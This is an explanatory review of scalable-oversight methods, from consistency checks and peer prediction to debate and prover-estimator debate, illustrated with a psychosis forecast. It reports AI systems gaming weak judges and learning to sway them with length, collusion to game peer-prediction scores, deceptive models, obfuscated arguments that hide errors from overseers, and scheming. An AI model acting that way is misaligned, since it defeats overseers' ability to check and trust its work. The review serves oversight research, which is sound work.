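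Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for contradictions in models' outputs to find errors when people cannot grade the models. They started with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a chessboard does not change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the program's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In one example, the program recommended a move that cut its estimate of its winning chances from 68% to 0%. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

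Fluri and colleagues then tested two OpenAI language models on forecasts of events years away. The table shows how often the models broke each rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
| Forecasts of sports records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42% | 16% |
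| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

In their third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

The chess results also show that a model can fail a consistency check and still outperform human experts. Leela Chess Zero gives inconsistent evaluations but beats every human player. If a psychosis model's predictions are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, but the model may still be more accurate than the psychiatrist, who might fail the same check.

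### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, with overall correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. The most informative check was whether P(A) × P(B given A) equalled P(A and B), with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. The weighted-average rule in the cannabis example was much less reliable, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.77. Part of the relationship is probably due to more capable models being both more consistent and more accurate.

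Newer models pass some simple checks easily. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two of them. Harder checks still reveal contradictions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's returns on various shares and measured the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting each model's contradictions. This profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most consistent model to 20% for the least consistent. The models' Brier scores differed much less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more consistent models were usually more accurate.

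Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant details in a prompt could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Even relevant information, such as a news headline about the company, increased it. This is a concern for psychiatry, where notes contain plenty of relevant and irrelevant details.

If contradictions reveal errors, removing them might improve accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and a search engine. The table shows how several methods changed the forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) and two kinds of contradiction. The first kind is between forecasts that should add up to 100%, and the second is between forecasts where one should be at least as high as the other.

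| Method | Brier score | Errors in totals | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Have a language model reconcile them without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did the least for accuracy, and one of them made it worse. The trained model did best, but its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7% without the reasoning behind the forecasts in its input. A contradiction therefore seems most useful as a reason to re-examine the evidence, since an overseer who only adjusts the cannabis forecasts until they agree may hide the error.

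A model can pass every consistency check without distinguishing one patient from another. It could give every high-risk patient a 14% risk of psychosis within one year and 20% within two, whatever their notes contained. These forecasts would match the base rates and never contradict each other. The model's 60% and the psychiatrist's 15% could also each belong to a consistent set of forecasts. Consistency checks can therefore cast doubt on a psychosis prediction but cannot confirm it. They also have little to test in a simple formula such as Bonnett and colleagues' pooled model, which uses no text and gives only a one-year risk.

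### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Latent-class estimation, which infers judges' accuracy from their pattern of agreement, treats the truth as a hidden variable and looks for the error rates that best explain the answers. If p is the share of patients with the condition, the chance that two tests are both positive is

P(both positive) = Se₁ Se₂ p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p)

where Se and Sp are each test's sensitivity and specificity. The first term covers patients with the condition whom both tests catch, and the second covers people without it whom both tests wrongly flag.

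The formula assumes that the tests make independent errors, meaning that one test's mistake on a patient does not make the other's more likely. Even then, two tests in one population do not provide enough information, because there are five unknowns (p and the four accuracy figures) but only three independent counts: patients positive on both tests, on the first alone and on the second alone. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes Hui and Walter's solution of using both tests in two populations, which gives six counts for six unknowns. The condition must be more common in one population than in the other, and each test must be equally accurate in both. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that with three tests, one population is enough, because there are seven counts for seven unknowns.

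In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating patients' true responses from conflicting records. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes how the method gives each judge a "confusion matrix", which shows how often the judge gives each answer for each possible truth. A computer estimates the truth from the judges' answers and uses that to estimate each judge's error rates. It then re-estimates the truth, giving more weight to the better judges, and repeats the process. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), three judges are enough if their errors are independent and each judge's answers carry some information about the truth.

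Shared errors can make these methods badly wrong. Suppose two judges each catch 60% of future psychosis cases and correctly clear 85% of other patients. They assess large numbers of patients at two clinics, where 20% and 40% will develop psychosis. Now suppose the second judge sometimes repeats the first judge's answer, right or wrong. Hui and Walter's method would then give these estimates:

| Cases in which the second judge repeats the first | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Estimated psychosis rate at the first clinic |
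|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 85% | 20% |
| 25% | 72% | 91% | 23% |
| 50% | 82% | 95% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 24% |

The judges are equally accurate in every row. The method treats their shared errors as evidence of skill, and if they always agree, it estimates that both have perfect accuracy.

Researchers may not be able to detect from the answers alone that tests share errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Estimates of those two tests' sensitivity were typically about nine percentage points too high, and sometimes 40. The usual checks identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests in 50% to 65% of cases.

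Independence is especially hard to defend for forecasts. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does not treat two antibody tests as independent, because both measure the same biological process. Judges who forecast psychosis from the same interview are not independent either. If a patient seems very ill at the first visit but then recovers, most of the judges will make the same wrong forecast. The hidden variable that the method recovers may be "looks ill today" rather than "will become psychotic".

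Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show how little remains without the assumption of independence. If language models' errors can depend on each other in any way, their answers alone are compatible with any rate of the condition from 0% to 100%. Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. If a panel of models flags a share f of patients, and its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, the true rate must satisfy

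(f + b − 1) / b ≤ true rate ≤ f / a

If a panel flags 24% of patients and has a sensitivity of at least 60% and a specificity of at least 85%, the true rate is between 11% and 40%. But overseers would need to get those accuracy figures from patients whose outcomes they already know. Agreement alone therefore cannot confirm a psychosis forecast. A large disagreement between two forecasts for the same patient is more useful, because it shows that at least one is wrong.

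### Language models that make the same mistakes

Asking language models from several companies may not give an overseer independent opinions, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

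Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct, and made more accurate models look worse. Using a language model as the judge instead of the psychiatrist would therefore not solve the original problem.

Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

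Models can also make these mistakes confidently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some wrong answers that each gave consistently. The comparison covered only 46 questions, too few to establish how common this is, but it shows why agreement between different companies' models does not prove that an answer is correct.

### Using another model to find errors

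Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use disagreement between models as a warning. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer without writing its own. The method measures how unexpected the second model finds each token, a word or part of a word, in the first model's answer:

CMP = exp[−(1/T) Σ log pᵥ(token t)]

CMP stands for cross-model perplexity, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pᵥ is the probability the second model assigned to each token. A high CMP suggests an error. For a single-token answer, CMP is 20 if the second model assigned that token a 5% probability and 2 if it assigned 50%.

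On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. A high score could lead a psychosis clinic to review the 60% forecast, but it would not distinguish an error from a discovery, because a model that had found a new sign of psychosis would also give answers to which other models assign low probability. A low score would only weakly support the forecast, because both models might make the same mistake.

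SUDO, a method for clinical models, uses old outcomes to check predictions for new patients. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *SUDO*, designed it for cases where a model moves to a hospital with different patients and nobody has labelled the new data. A psychosis clinic could adapt it as follows:

1. Run the model on new patients and group them by forecast, such as everyone with a risk of 80% to 90%.
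2. Temporarily label a sample from one group as future psychosis cases.
3. Train a separate classifier to distinguish these patients from past patients who stayed well.
4. Test the classifier on other past patients whose outcomes are known.
5. Repeat the process with the opposite label, this time using past patients who became psychotic as the comparison, and see which classifier does better.

If the first classifier does better, the new patients resemble past patients who became psychotic. If the two do about equally well, the group is probably mixed. A group with a correct forecast of 60% is mixed, so SUDO should show only a slight lean towards psychosis.

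Kiyasseh and colleagues compared SUDO's results with the true share of positive cases in each group. The strength of the correlation was 0.76 and 0.84 for two skin-cancer models, 0.79 for a tumour-detection model, and 0.95 for a model that read cancer patients' notes. SUDO worked even for skin-cancer models that had become much less accurate on the new images. But it needs reliable labels for the old cases: in a simulation, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33 when the researchers reversed half of those labels at random.

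SUDO can give a psychosis model some support by showing whether the patients the model flags resemble earlier patients who became ill. This support is indirect and applies to groups, not to the 19-year-old alone. It also depends on the same signs indicating the same risk in both the newer and earlier patients. If the newer patients use stronger cannabis, for example, a correct high forecast could look too high.

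### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction rewards people or models for giving informative answers when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, tries to predict each answer. The expert can be much weaker than the models it assesses. A model earns points if its answer helps the expert predict the others:

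score of s = Σₜ Σⱼ [log Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pⱼ(Aₜ)]

Here Aₛ is the answer from the model being scored, Aₜ is a second model's answer, and Pⱼ is the probability that expert j gives to Aₜ. Suppose expert j gives a 30% chance that the second model will predict psychosis, then raises it to 60% after reading the first model's answer. If the second model does predict psychosis, the first model scores log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. If the second model predicts no psychosis, the first scores log(0.40/0.70) = −0.56.

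A forecaster that always gives the base rate passes every consistency check, but peer prediction does not reward it, because an answer that never changes adds nothing to what the expert already knows.

If a scheme rewards models only for agreeing, they can all answer "no psychosis" for every patient and get the maximum reward. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which no model can gain by changing only its own answer, but the answers reveal nothing about the patients. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that in the original peer-prediction method, published by Miller and colleagues in 2005, such equilibria can give rewards at least as high as telling the truth does. Qiu and colleagues' formula removes the reward for constant answers by subtracting what the expert already expected. They prove that honest answers then form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant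 a higher expected reward. The proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. A second proof relaxes this assumption for large, diverse groups.

Neither proof covers collusion. Suppose the models secretly agree to predict psychosis for every patient born in an odd-numbered month. An expert that has learned their answers match, but not why, would find each answer very helpful for predicting the others. The models could then earn high scores without assessing any patient.

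Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a geometry puzzle in slides headed "Evaluating Expertise as a Layperson". The problem is to find how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows the right answer can guess that others will say three, while people who say three are unlikely to predict that anyone will say four. A layperson could identify the better mathematician by checking which one correctly predicts the other's answer. Unlike debate between AI systems, this does not require the layperson to follow an argument.

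This simple version is easy to cheat. A participant can predict others' answers honestly but answer the puzzle at random, so that nobody can predict theirs. The formula above prevents this by scoring each participant's answer on how much it helps a third party predict the others' answers.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions with known answers, which they hid from the scoring system. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. Further training with peer-prediction rewards restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, language models acting as ordinary judges did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive answers when the models they assessed were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

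These results are promising for keeping a model honest, but they do not show that peer prediction can verify forecasts. The scores only rank participants against each other, so someone would score highest even in a group of poor forecasters. Models that make the same mistake can also predict each other well. According to the slides, a participant has no incentive to report something that it knows nobody else has noticed. If one model detects a sign of psychosis in the 19-year-old's speech that no other judge can, peer prediction may not reward it for reporting the sign. Reviewers could use a low score as a reason to examine a forecast more closely, but they could not treat a high score as confirmation.

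### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no expert knows the right answer, but each can recognise some wrong ones. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be confident that the problem is not the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgements to estimate a model's accuracy. Each question has several possible answers, and one specialist is responsible for each answer. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's answer is correct.

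When the specialist rules an option out, the researchers check whether the model chose it. If q is the share of these cases in which the model avoided the rejected option, its estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The formula works because, with K options, a wrong answer has a one in K − 1 chance of being the option the specialist rejected, so each match represents K − 1 errors on average. Suppose there are four options and specialists reject one in each of 300 cases. If the model chose the rejected option in 30 of them, it probably made about 90 errors, so its estimated accuracy is 70%. Counting only the 30 visible errors would give 90%.

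This estimate is less precise than one based on full answers. With four options and a true accuracy of 70%, researchers would need almost four times as many cases for the same precision. The estimate also depends on specialists being right when they reject an option. Suppose researchers ask about one option in each of 400 cases, and that option is correct in 100 of them. If specialists wrongly reject ten of those 100 and make no other mistakes, a perfect model chooses the rejected option in 10 of the 310 cases where specialists rejected one. Its estimated accuracy is then 90%, so the method can still underestimate the accuracy of a model that is better than the experts.

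Partitioned supervision could help test a model that explains a patient's present symptoms. The options might be early psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, the effects of a drug and an autoimmune brain disease, and a neurologist might be able to rule out the autoimmune disease. The method helps much less with a forecast. It needs at least three options, because ruling out one of two reveals the answer. A clinic could create three by asking whether psychosis will begin in the first year, in the second year or not within two years. But no specialist can safely rule out any of these for the 19-year-old, so the method can't test the forecast.

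## Debate and breaking a question into parts

Asking each specialist to rule out one answer breaks a question that nobody can answer into smaller, answerable ones. AI safety researchers have proposed more ambitious versions, in which AI systems help a person judge another system that knows more than the person does. The best known are debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. If a system forecast a 60% risk of psychosis, these methods could expose a wrong date in the patient's history or a misused statistic, but they could not show that the 60% figure is correct.

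### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on a game:

1. Two models see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, which may point out flaws in what the other has said.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses. The models, usually two copies of the same one, play many times and learn from the results.

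In one example, two models advise a traveller, one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller can check this one fact about passports instead of comparing everything about the two places.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent can find the weak point in any falsehood. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a given setting.

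In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can check. A judge working alone can confirm answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers come with a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose a model claims that 300 of 500 similar patients in a database became psychotic. It must also split the 300 between the two halves of the patient list. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After nine rounds of halving, the dispute is about a single patient, whose record the judge can read.

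Irving and colleagues' own experiment was much simpler. A program recognised handwritten digits from six pixels of each image with 59.4% accuracy. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for questions that people cannot answer but can break up. A person splits a question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers until it can produce such answers directly. The person can then use this stronger model to answer the parts of harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

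Amplification relies on people to find the right parts of a question and combine the answers. Debate relies less on the judge to find them, because the opponent looks for the weak point. Christiano and colleagues showed that systems trained with amplification could learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks, which are much tidier than a patient's history.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the third approach. People rate an AI agent's work, a "reward model" learns to predict their ratings, and the agent is trained to get high predicted ratings. In the recursive version, described in the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the trained agent helps people rate the next agent's work on a harder task.

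For psychosis, one agent might learn to find every mention of daily functioning in a patient's notes. It could help a psychiatrist rate a second agent's summary of the patient's history, and the second agent could help rate a third agent's forecast. This assumes the ratings stay accurate at every stage, since each agent depends on the one before. The last stage is the weakest, because even a psychiatrist with a perfect summary may not recognise a good forecast.

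### A debate about the 19-year-old

Suppose one model argues that the 19-year-old's risk of psychosis is high and another that it is low. The high-risk model points out that the patient's daily functioning has fallen sharply. The low-risk model replies that the decline followed a parent's death in March and is probably grief. The high-risk model answers that the patient's college attendance had already halved in January. The psychiatrist can check the order of events in the attendance record without weighing the whole case.

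Debate could also catch a misused base rate. If the low-risk model cites the rate of psychosis among all psychiatric patients, its opponent can point out that this patient meets the criteria for clinical high risk, and that about 20% of such patients develop psychosis within two years. If the high-risk model cites the older figure of 29%, the low-risk model can correct it. The psychiatrist can check both claims against published guidelines.

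None of this settles whether the risk is 60% or 15%. The attendance record makes grief a poor explanation for the start of the decline, but the psychiatrist still needs to know how much such a decline raises the risk, which depends on what happened to many other patients. The record also cannot show what has not happened yet. Irving and colleagues note that debating a coin toss is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and in this case nobody will know the outcome for two years.

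A model may also rely on a pattern that no argument can convey. Suppose it has learned from thousands of recordings that a certain mix of pauses, pitch and word choice often precedes psychosis. Both debaters may agree that the patient's speech has this mix, but the judge cannot tell from the recording why it matters. A table of past patients' outcomes might persuade the judge, and the halving procedure could verify the table. The outcomes would then be the evidence, and the debate would only help to check them.

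Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a model for admitting ignorance when it can justify doing so. For this patient, the most honest debate might end with both models agreeing that the notes are not enough to tell a 15% risk from a 60% risk. But if judges accept that answer too easily, models will give it every time.

### Testing oversight with known answers

To test these methods, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues formalised it in 2022. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use an oversight method to try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help. Researchers then compare those answers with the experts' own.

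Psychosis prediction may have no experts to form the top layer, but recorded outcomes can take their place. Psychiatrists could estimate each patient's risk from old records with the outcomes removed, then read a debate between two models and estimate it again. If their Brier scores improved more than those of colleagues who read only one model's argument, debate would have helped. Nobody appears to have published a test of debate on diagnosis or prognosis.

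Most experiments on other subjects compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge hears from only one adviser. The researchers usually make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge. That includes a psychiatrist reading a model's explanation of its own 60% forecast.

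Khan and others (2024) tested debate on questions about a passage that the judges could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy because the debaters brought up evidence from the passage. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that, in consultancy, stronger advisers made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. Kenton and others (2024) gave weaker AI judges problems in maths, coding and logic that the judges could see in full, and debate helped less.

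In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence, not from checking it better. Debate may therefore help when a psychiatric record is too long for a busy clinician to read. The results are less encouraging for using debate to weigh evidence that everyone has already read.

### Human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closest to a medical test. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after hearing from one or two copies of GPT-4o. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks.

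*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the participants began with a mistaken view of their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. The table shows how often judges were right.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
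|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific developments (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, consultancy did the most harm when the judge started out right and the adviser was wrong; the judge switched to the wrong answer after about half of those sessions. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for consultancy. But 0.231 is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%.

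Random changes of mind could explain part of the 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' study, because the debate group started well below 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which gives its final accuracy a 95% interval of 47% to 67%. This group alone therefore does not show that people who read a debate do better than guessing. When the researchers added people who had read a debate in another experiment, accuracy was 61.3%, which is stronger evidence. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65.3%.

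A debater's style also affects judges' verdicts. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the verdicts of 369 people shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that argued in a style meant to exploit a bias, whether or not that side was right.

### AI judges and training by debate

Results with AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

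Elasky and colleagues paired strong models with weaker judges on coding and logic problems, and had a critic agree or disagree with each proposed solution. The critic improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. Their explanation is that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

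A clinic could copy this at little expense by asking a second model to criticise the first model's forecast. But researchers would need patient outcomes to learn whether the critic recognises bad forecasts better than the psychiatrist does. Elasky and colleagues also cite work by Engels and others in which debate did best of four oversight games, but all four failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger.

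Some judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

Debate was first proposed as a training method, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that it can work as one. The researchers trained a Google Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. When the judge worked alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic that tried to show the judge the errors in a solution largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without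 it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, without a limit, it learned to sway the judge and win almost every time by writing at length. Developers of psychosis models have less need for a critic in training because they can train on recorded outcomes, which correspond to the correct answers in this experiment.

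Successful training alone would not establish that a model is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) bases the case for trusting an AI research agent on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

### Errors that nobody can find

A dishonest debater may be able to win with an argument that contains a fatal error nobody can locate. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments in which people played the debaters and the judge. The dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments.

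Suppose a model defends a 5% forecast with 100 linked calculations about overlapping groups of patients, and one calculation is wrong. Its opponent correctly concludes that the forecast is too low but cannot identify the wrong calculation. If it challenges one at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge cannot reject the argument just because the opponent says it contains an error somewhere, since a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

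*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which an honest model can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can check. This loses much of the appeal of debate, which is that the judge has to follow only one line of the argument.

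Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two models different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high, too low or correct.
4. That smaller claim becomes the new main claim, and the process repeats.

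In each round, the judge checks whether the estimator's probabilities for the parts fit its probability for the whole. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. The prover gains points if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover predicted and loses points otherwise. The number of points at stake more than doubles each round, so a late win outweighs all earlier losses combined.

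The estimator can give low probabilities to many of the 100 calculations without having to find a hidden error. If the prover cannot locate the error either, it cannot reliably identify which probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can keep the prover's average reward close to zero.

An honest prover can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A chain of ten independent steps that must all be right is unstable. If each step has a 90% probability, the conclusion has a probability of only 35%. An argument that needs any two of three independent pieces of evidence is much more stable, because at 90% each, the conclusion has a probability of 97%. If a true claim has no stable argument in its favour, the honest prover loses,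 so the method rejects some true claims in order to protect against false ones.

Three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version and repaired the proof by changing the definition of stability. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the method, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think the method solved the examples from 2020. The original problem was to tell honest arguments of this delicate kind from dishonest ones, which a method that rejects both does not do. Brown-Cohen and Irving also leave open whether a person shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

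### Judgement and overlapping evidence

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute see this question of independence as a weakness of existing oversight methods in general. They examine a plan to have AI agents do much of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. People would use that research to estimate the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be convincing but disastrously wrong, even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

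The argument starts from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one is such a task, whereas recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. If people train an agent on hard-to-supervise tasks by rewarding work they approve of, the errors that remain will be the ones they are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, produce more research than anyone can review carefully, or rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

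One remedy would be to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people cannot. The other is to break a hard task into easier parts, as debate and amplification do. Bowkis and colleagues identify two obstacles to the second approach.

The first is that some of the parts still need judgement. One part of a safety assessment might be to decide how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true. For the 19-year-old, a document can settle when attendance fell, but not whether the suspicion of classmates borders on delusion or is an understandable reaction to bullying. Dividing that question further may not bring psychiatrists closer to agreement.

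The second obstacle is putting the parts back together. Debate usually treats an answer as a deduction, so if the parts are true, the whole is true. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities whose uncertainties may be correlated. Ten studies might each suggest that a system is safe, but if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they will all be wrong. Studies can share errors because the same AI model wrote them, their reviewers have the same biases, or they use the same methods. Some of these links are hard to spot, since a group of studies can be related even when no two are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols cannot satisfactorily recombine such evidence.

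Irving and colleagues recognised part of the difficulty in 2018. They suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works when the considerations can simply be added together, but the researchers were not sure that it works in general.

A psychosis forecast shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose 20% of high-risk patients become psychotic, and that poor concentration, falling grades and withdrawal from friends are each twice as common among those who do. The odds of psychosis before considering these markers are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the markers occur independently within each group, a patient with all three has odds of

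0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, a risk of 67%.

But all three might result from months of bad sleep and always appear together. The second and third markers would then add no information, and the odds would be

0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a risk of 33%.

In a debate, both models could agree that the patient has all three markers and that each one doubles the odds on its own. Everything the judge checked would be true, yet a forecast of 67% would be twice the real risk. The opponent could object that the markers overlap, but the judge would then have to choose a figure between 33% and 67%, and could not tell from one patient's record how often the markers occur together in other patients.

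AI judges on a panel can also make correlated errors. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how this correlation affects the reliability of the panel's vote, by which ten judges with a correlation of 0.7 are worth only about 1.4 independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on one benchmark in panels made up of copies of a single model. Predictions of a panel's accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for the measured correlation were typically off by less than one. Researchers can therefore handle correlated evidence if they can measure the correlation, but measuring shared errors requires cases with known answers.

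### How far the argument applies to prognosis

Psychosis researchers have past cases with known outcomes, so they can fit a statistical model that estimates what each marker adds once the others are known, as Bonnett and colleagues' pooled model does with its three measurements. If poor concentration, falling grades and withdrawal always occur together, the fitted model will not count them as three separate pieces of evidence. Researchers can also test the combined forecast without a debate, by counting how many patients with all three markers become psychotic. Among 30 such patients, about 20 should become psychotic if the markers are independent, and about 10 if they overlap completely.

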